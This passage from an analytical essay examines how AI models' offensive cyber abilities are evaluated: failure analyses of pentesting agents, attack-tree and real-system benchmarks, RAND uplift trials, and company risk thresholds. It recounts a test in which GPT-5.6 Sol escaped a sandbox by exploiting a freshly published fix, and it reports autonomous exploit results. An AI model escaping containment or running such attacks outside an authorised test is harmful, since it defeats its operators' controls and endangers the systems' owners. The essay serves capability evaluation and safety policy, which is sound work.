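In 46 of the 54 failures, the agent targeted the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. Only one failure occurred because the agent never found the flaw, and the published summary doesn't classify the other seven. Koyalwar concludes that the agent's main difficulty is acting on what it knows.

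The examples suggest that "doing" covers several abilities. One agent named the right vulnerability and technique three times in forty turns but moved on to something else each time, which is a failure of choice. Another worked out the whole attack but left one character in a web form unencoded, which is an error in execution. A third read the correct server name in a file but then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server, which is a failure to keep track of what it knew.

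An agent that attacks the right flaw may still lack some of the knowledge it needs. For example, it may recognise a database injection but not know that database's syntax. A second run with the relevant manual would help to separate missing knowledge from a failure to act.

Koyalwar acknowledges that the study did not separate inability from poor elicitation, such as too few turns or an unhelpful prompt. Two instruments that Koyalwar tried differed about fivefold in how many failures they attributed to elicitation. If one attributed 8 of the 46 failures to it, for example, the other would attribute about 40. The first result would suggest that the models can't do the work, and the second that a better test would show they can.

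There is also reason for caution because one person classified the failures, and the supporting data are in a conference talk rather than in the summary. Koyalwar could read the open models' full reasoning but only summaries of the closed models' reasoning, so the explanations for the closed models' failures are less certain.

### Newer models in an older framework

PentestGPT dates from 2024, when models lost track of long attacks more easily. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran a newer open model, Kimi K2.5, in that older framework, with a person typing in the commands the model proposed. They also ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a newer version of PentestGPT that works by itself. Both models attacked three well-known practice machines.

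Kimi solved the easiest machine in all five attempts but never solved the other two. It completed 7 of 14 steps on one of them, and 9 and 7 of 14 steps in its two attempts on the other. Claude solved all three machines every time, but it ran in a different framework, so the difference in results could come from the model, the framework or both. Public walkthroughs exist for all three machines, so either model may have memorized parts of the solutions.

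In all three of Kimi's failed attempts, according to the study, it had found information that pointed towards a solution but then repeated variations of an approach that wasn't working. In one, it found a file whose name was the password it needed, tried the file's contents as the password instead, and then spent about ten rounds guessing passwords. In another, it repeated analysis it had already done, as though it had forgotten the results, but it ultimately failed because it misread a web address as a location in memory.

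Lovelace and colleagues also tested whether forgetting was the main problem by giving the agent a record of what it had already examined. The agent didn't solve more machines with the record in either framework. In the older framework, they tested the record only on the easiest machine, where Kimi already succeeded every time, and it nearly tripled Kimi's thinking time per round. Claude never repeated a task with the same objective on any of the three machines, with or without the record, so the record had no forgetting to prevent. These results don't contradict the benefit of memory on GOAD, where attacks are longer and an agent has more to forget.

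On a longer target, three runs with Claude Opus 5 used up their limit of 60 decisions without taking over the machine. In each run, the model chose 51 to 58 examination and testing tasks, and in two of the runs it never attempted an attack. As before, it did not repeat identical tasks. Lovelace and colleagues think the model failed to commit to an attack. But they did not score these runs against a checklist of steps, so it isn't clear that the model had found anything worth attacking. If it hadn't, continuing to search was reasonable, and it may have failed because it was missing a fact.

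### Counting wrong turns

All these studies of failed runs depend on someone's judgement about what an agent should have done. For *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's staff try to settle that in advance. They study a real incident and draw its possible steps as an attack tree, a diagram in which each branch is a way towards the goal and each step lists what an attacker must already have. They then build a new environment around the tree. Some environments include simulated employees, whom the model may have to deceive, and monitoring tools that react to an attack.

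The tree lets an evaluator measure some bad choices. If a step requires an administrator's password and the model attempts it without one, the evaluator can record the mistake without inferring the model's reasoning. Irregular says it records wrong branches, dead ends, poor troubleshooting and "context drift", as well as how far the model's choices diverge from the best ones. It tests single tasks, sequences along one branch, and whole campaigns, so it can check whether a model that can complete each step separately can also combine them.

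However, the best choice is only the best one the designers thought of. In Koyalwar's audit, half of all successful runs departed from the intended route. An agent that finds a shorter route could appear to have chosen wrongly unless a person reviews the run.

Irregular says that performance in these new environments reflects reasoning rather than memorised patterns. But a model also needs a lot of stored knowledge to do well in them, as it does with Zero Energy. The firm admits that its measures of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse.

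Irregular ran CyScenarioBench on GPT-6 Astra and, according to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, on the older Sol. Astra's average of 59% measures its overall performance, not how many wrong branches it took or whether it recovered from them. The benchmark's description doesn't give those results for any model. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the attack trees are complete or whether a move recorded as a wrong turn really was one.

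## Does it matter how a model succeeded, if the attack works?

Researchers have put much effort into explaining why a model solved or failed a challenge, but someone who runs a hospital's network may not care. If an intruder uses a model to encrypt the patient records, the hospital loses access to them whether the model derived the attack by reasoning or reproduced it from training data. On this view, evaluators should count successful attacks and leave the study of recall and reasoning to people curious about language models.

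### The case for counting only successes

The best argument that it doesn't matter how a model succeeded is that attackers often don't need new methods. NotPetya, an attack that caused billions of dollars of damage in June 2017, spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier. A model that could only repeat published methods could have exploited that flaw on machines that didn't have the fix.

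Owners also have more fixes to install. According to CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* (2026), nearly two-thirds as many CVEs had been published by late June 2026 as in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about a third higher than the 2025 total. CrowdStrike sells security software, but anyone can check the count in the public CVE catalogue.

Users can have very little time to install a fix. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. Sol looked through the sandbox's public source code and noticed a bug fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the fix concerned security, built an attack on the version without it, and obtained the flag five hours after the fix appeared. The developers released the corrected version four days later, so for most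 of that time an attacker could have used the method on every installed copy.

None of this shows what share of real attacks use known flaws. CrowdStrike also reports that the number of flaws attackers exploited before anyone had disclosed them rose 42% in a year, and remembering a method doesn't help a model find those. Even after that rise, such flaws could still account for a small share of all attacks.

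A flaw can also be publicly known without the model having memorized an attack on it. Few CVEs get public attack code within a year, so a model usually has to build the attack from a short description, and Sol had even less to start from. Someone who worries only about unpatched systems therefore still has some reason to ask whether a model can do more than repeat attacks it has memorized.

### What happens when the targets are patched

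The reply to the outcome-only view is that past successes matter to an evaluator mainly as a way of predicting later ones, and the prediction depends on how the model succeeded. Suppose a share $u$ of the systems that an agent attacks have a published flaw that nobody has fixed. If the agent breaks into those with probability $p_1$ and into the others with probability $p_2$, its overall success rate is

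$$p = u\,p_1 + (1-u)\,p_2.$$

Suppose Agent C has memorised many published attacks and can do little else, while Agent D remembers fewer but is better at finding its own way into a system.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success on systems with a published flaw, $p_1$ | 80% | 50% |
| Success on other systems, $p_2$ | 2% | 30% |
| Overall, if 60% of systems have a published flaw | 49% | 42% |
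| Overall, if owners patch until only 10% do | 10% | 32% |

An evaluator who counts successes today would correctly call C the more dangerous agent. But a campaign to install fixes would cut C's success rate by four-fifths and D's by only a quarter. A government choosing between paying for such a campaign and restricting access to the model would want to know whether the agent was more like C or D.

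Giving the agents a search tool helps D much more than C, because D can now look up the published attacks it could not recall, while C could already recall them. Depriving the agents of relevant facts, for instance by testing them on software new to both, hurts C more.

A defender of the outcome-only view could accept all of this and answer that the evaluator should measure outcomes on patched and unpatched systems, with and without search. This is a good answer. The defender would have to accept that one success rate isn't enough, but the evaluator still wouldn't need a theory of what goes on inside the model. The experiments that separate recall from reasoning are mostly measurements of this kind.

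### Four inferences that go wrong

People who have only one success rate or test score tend to infer more from it than it supports. They commonly do this in four ways.

A model that improves on security questions may not get better at carrying out attacks. Amazon's Nova Premier improved on such questions without a consistent gain on CTF challenges. Companies still use question sets as part of their evidence about risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists cyber tests that AI companies cite, including CyberMetric and CTIBench for Amazon and SecBench for Microsoft. The Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, advises against relying on any single test.

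Even success at one practical stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that all those tested in 2026 completed its vulnerability research tasks, but only half could produce a working exploit on their own. A low quiz score isn't much reassurance either, because the model may do well once it can search the web.

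A failed run doesn't prove that a model is unable to carry out an attack. Agents completed 51 attacks only after Yu and colleagues gave them the CVE number, and a real attacker can also try again with a hint from a colleague, a forum post or another model. Sperisen and colleagues saw something similar happen by accident when one model used the progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money.

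This argument has a limit. In 65 other cases the CVE number didn't help enough, and an evaluator who assumes that every failure comes from one missing fact will overestimate models. The sensible course is to supply the fact and test the agent again. If it then succeeds, the original failure showed only that the agent can't do the task without being told where to look, which is a much weaker safety argument than showing that it can't do the task at all.

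When models competed in live contests through CTFusion, their solve rate on the new challenges was well under half their rate on public ones. Meanwhile, companies have run out of public tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. That would be alarming if the benchmarks were a fair sample of real systems.

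Memory is only one reason a model can do well on challenges but poorly on real systems. Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-task challenges at least once, and those are private, so it can't have read the solutions. Yet it solved only 19 of 197 challenges on real systems. Each single-task challenge was designed to have a solution, while a current phone may have no flaw that the person holding it can exploit. But SRE-Bench shows that a strong model can still do well on private tasks, so it would also be wrong to assume that a high public score must drop sharply on anything new.

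Removing everything about hacking from a model's training data might not remove its ability to hack. The best-known experiment on this kind of filtering concerns biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked the hazardous knowledge and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material largely failed to restore the knowledge. But the filtered models could still use the information when the researchers put it in the input.

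Filtering lowers $k$, the share of key facts the model holds, but may leave $a$, its success rate when it has the fact, unchanged. Model B from the original example would drop to 15% without any of the facts but reach 70% if given all of them. Whether filtering makes such a model safe therefore depends on whether an attacker can supply the facts.

Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data looks easier to overcome in cyber tasks than in biology. The target's source code, error messages and replies to a scan supply many of the facts. An agent can also check a guess in seconds by running it, whereas someone growing a culture may wait for days. And the text a developer would have to filter out is hard to separate from ordinary programming knowledge, since an explanation of how to avoid a memory error also explains how one arises. This is an argument by analogy, because *Deep Ignorance*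 did not test cyber skills. Filtering might still hold back a small model that runs without internet access.

### Real systems with nothing planted

Many evaluators now test models on flaws that nobody has published, partly to avoid the problem with public challenges. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, from June 2026, describes a systematic way of doing this. The company takes real phones, routers, databases and software services, leaves their normal defences on, and sets the agent a goal, such as reading someone's messages or running code on a server. It plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agent where to look. It standardises the starting position, including the agent's tools, information and budget, so that different models face the same problem.

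Irregular checks success with a hidden flag, as in a CTF. It also leaves markers that reveal partial success. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to detect which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning while it attacks through the browser, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

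Because there is no known solution, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how many people have examined the code, and how many steps an attack is likely to need, then revises the estimate after seeing what models do. The systems also change, and a flaw unknown in June may be public by September, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time.

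Irregular later ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The overall improvement is large, but the rows are odd. Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Apart from the Elite band, the predictions don't seem to rank the challenges very well, at least for these two models. That doesn't affect the comparison between them, since both faced the same challenges. It does make it risky to say that Astra has reached any particular level of difficulty. (Sol's earlier result of 19 out of 197 comes from a different set, so the rise to 34 out of 226 doesn't mean that Sol improved.)

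Not all 86 of Astra's successes are discoveries. Some challenges use old versions of software with flaws that are already public, and the agent has to turn one into a working attack. Irregular labels these challenges separately because they measure a different skill, but the totals include both kinds. Astra did find several unknown flaws that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a complete attack on an ordinary user would need a second flaw to escape it.

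OpenAI has since reported larger numbers for GPT-6 Cyber, a model it offers to vetted security teams. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These counts come from the company that sells the model. They show that the model can make discoveries, but judging how efficiently it does so would require the cost and the number of attempts.

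### Did Mythos Preview find more, or did people look harder?

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get access at first, to secure important software. The research organisation Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached one conclusion about finding flaws and another about exploiting them.

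Epoch AI measured how well models exploit flaws by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several of the benchmarks, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyberGym, give the model a description of the flaw. The index is therefore better evidence that Mythos Preview can build a working attack when given that knowledge than that it can build one without it.

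Epoch AI's count of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also set aside up to $100 million in credits for finding vulnerabilities. If companies suddenly pay for many more searches, they will find more flaws even if the model hasn't changed.

Earlier models could find flaws too. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* mentions an agent that found and patched a flaw in the SQLite database during a competition in 2024, and 15 previously unknown flaws that Berkeley researchers found in 2025 with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE, which claims that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples. AISLE's claim is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding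 it in a large program.

The most useful comparison comes from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, because other AI tools had reportedly already examined its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out not to be real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One program isn't enough to settle whether it is better, and curl may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms, and that its advantage on a fixed budget is unclear.

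### What a new flaw proves about reasoning

A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published, but discovering one proves little else by itself. Even this inference needs care. Sol's escape from the sandbox began with a public fix that was less than an hour old. Sol couldn't have memorised the fix, which didn't exist when it was trained, but the fix helped it find the weak spot.

Most new flaws are new examples of familiar types. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but reported that it found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. One of Irregular's phone challenges shows how knowledge of a type guides the search. The agent had to take a file from the phone's downloads folder using an app with no special permissions. Models listed the system components that had access to such files, chose a few, reverse-engineered their code, and looked for one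 that would fetch the file on the app's behalf. Security people call such a component a "confused deputy", and textbooks describe this type of flaw. A model that had never read about it would have had much less reason to look for one.

Calling that recall would be unfair, though, because the textbook doesn't cover which component on this phone can be confused, or how. On another phone, Astra found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. Astra took the relevant components apart, tried the method on message databases it had created, and then used it on the target message. It probably learned the general facts about permissions in training, but it can't have learned the route through that particular phone or the result of the trial run that way.

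Discovering a flaw is good evidence of reasoning when the search was short and directed, and weaker evidence when the model or its operators tried thousands of places. The number of attempts, the cost and the number of false alarms are therefore more useful for judging reasoning than the number of flaws found. If a model raises fifty alarms for each real flaw, it may be matching patterns while the people who check its reports do the reasoning.

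Evaluators can also control how much a familiar flaw helps. *ZeroDayBench*, as Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub (2026) summarises it, moves 22 real vulnerabilities into different open-source programs, then tests models at five levels of supplied information. The models therefore face known types of flaw in new places. A model that found these flaws but missed comparable ones that don't resemble any published flaw would be relying heavily on resemblance. If it found both equally often, general knowledge and reasoning would matter more than knowledge of the original vulnerability.

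### Novices with chatbots and agents on their own

How a model succeeded also matters for safety policy, because a model can be dangerous either by teaching someone or by acting itself. RAND has studied both dangers with the same set of challenges.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use 2025 AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not. Participants attempted three complete attacks of increasing difficulty. Few of the benefits were statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed to complete the harder attacks.

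On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training. If about half of the participants were novices, and about half of those finished, the standard error for novices would be roughly 11 points. The 95% interval would then run from a small decrease to a 40-point increase, so the estimated gain would be large but not statistically significant. The trial is therefore better evidence that 2025 chatbots didn't enable novices to complete hard attacks than that they didn't help novices with easy ones.

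The AI helped mainly with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, and perhaps the motivation to continue, but didn't speed up every later step in the same way. Half of the people with AI access also ran into refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests.

For the second study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

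The two studies had very different results, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from using newer models, giving them tools, or letting them operate the computer directly instead of through a novice. The second study had no novice participants, so the claim that novices can now do this is inferred from how little the researchers had to do. That inference seems reasonable, although anyone using the agent still has to install it and choose a target.

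A chatbot's knowledge affects the target only through the person using the chatbot. A novice has to understand the advice, type the command correctly, notice that the reply is an error, and describe the error well enough to get better advice. In the login example, telling someone what event 4624 means doesn't make her a good investigator. An agent takes over all of the novice's steps, so the novice's weaknesses no longer matter.

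This may be why other results on who benefits from AI differ. Hack The Box, a training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. RAND's estimates, by contrast, were higher for novices. But Hack The Box did not assign teams at random, and people in its competition still worked alongside the agents.

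The two risks also grow differently. Suppose a novice with a helpful chatbot attacks one company a week and succeeds 10% of the time, or about five times a year. An agent that attacks a hundred companies a week and succeeds only 2% of the time would succeed 104 times a year. Better answers from the chatbot raise the novice's total, but the agent's total grows with the number of attacks it can run, even if it is less reliable than the novice. The safeguards also differ, because closing an account stops an agent that depends on it, while someone who has learned a technique from a chatbot still knows it.

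### What the companies' thresholds measure

Many AI companies have published frameworks that define when a model's cyber abilities call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum compiled its members' thresholds as of January 2026. The table below gives shortened descriptions, grouped in the last column by what a model would have to do.

| Company | What the threshold describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
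| Amazon | Materially helping a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Assistance |
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Assistance or automation |
| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Assistance |
| Meta | Automatically taking over a well-protected company network, among other results | Outcome |
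| Microsoft, "High" level | Meaningfully helping people of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks | Assistance |
| OpenAI, "High" level | Removing bottlenecks by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Automation |

The Forum classifies Meta's thresholds as based on outcomes and the rest as based on capability. None of the thresholds depends on how much a model knows. Microsoft comes closest to mentioning knowledge. Its lowest level includes models that can answer questions about threats but can't plan or carry out an attack.

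Even so, the wording of these thresholds makes the source of a success matter. Amazon asks about help beyond what other public research and tools provide. A chatbot that recites a published attack adds little by that standard, because the user could have found it with a search engine, whereas an agent that carries out the same attack may add a lot. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of unknown flaws as an important sign of danger. A model that solves a challenge by remembering the answer has discovered nothing, so that success shouldn't count towards a threshold for discovering flaws, though it would still count towards one for helping people attack unpatched systems.

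The thresholds have been changing. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but has no separate one for cyberattacks, though Anthropic still tests its models' cyber skills. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, so its wording may change too.

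*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI's emphasis on automation, arguing that AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. RAND's first study found little sign of this effect with 2025 chatbots, and its second suggests that automation arrived soon afterwards. But neither study tested what an expert could do with a 2026 agent, and the Forum notes that the frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers.

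OpenAI has a "Critical" level above "High". According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In September OpenAI announced that Astra met this threshold. Irregular, which tested Astra for the company, found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI also ran its own tests and because "hardened" and "fully hardened" may not mean the same thing. The Forum admits that there is little agreement on best practice in defence, so two evaluators could watch the same attack succeed and still disagree about whether the model had met the threshold.
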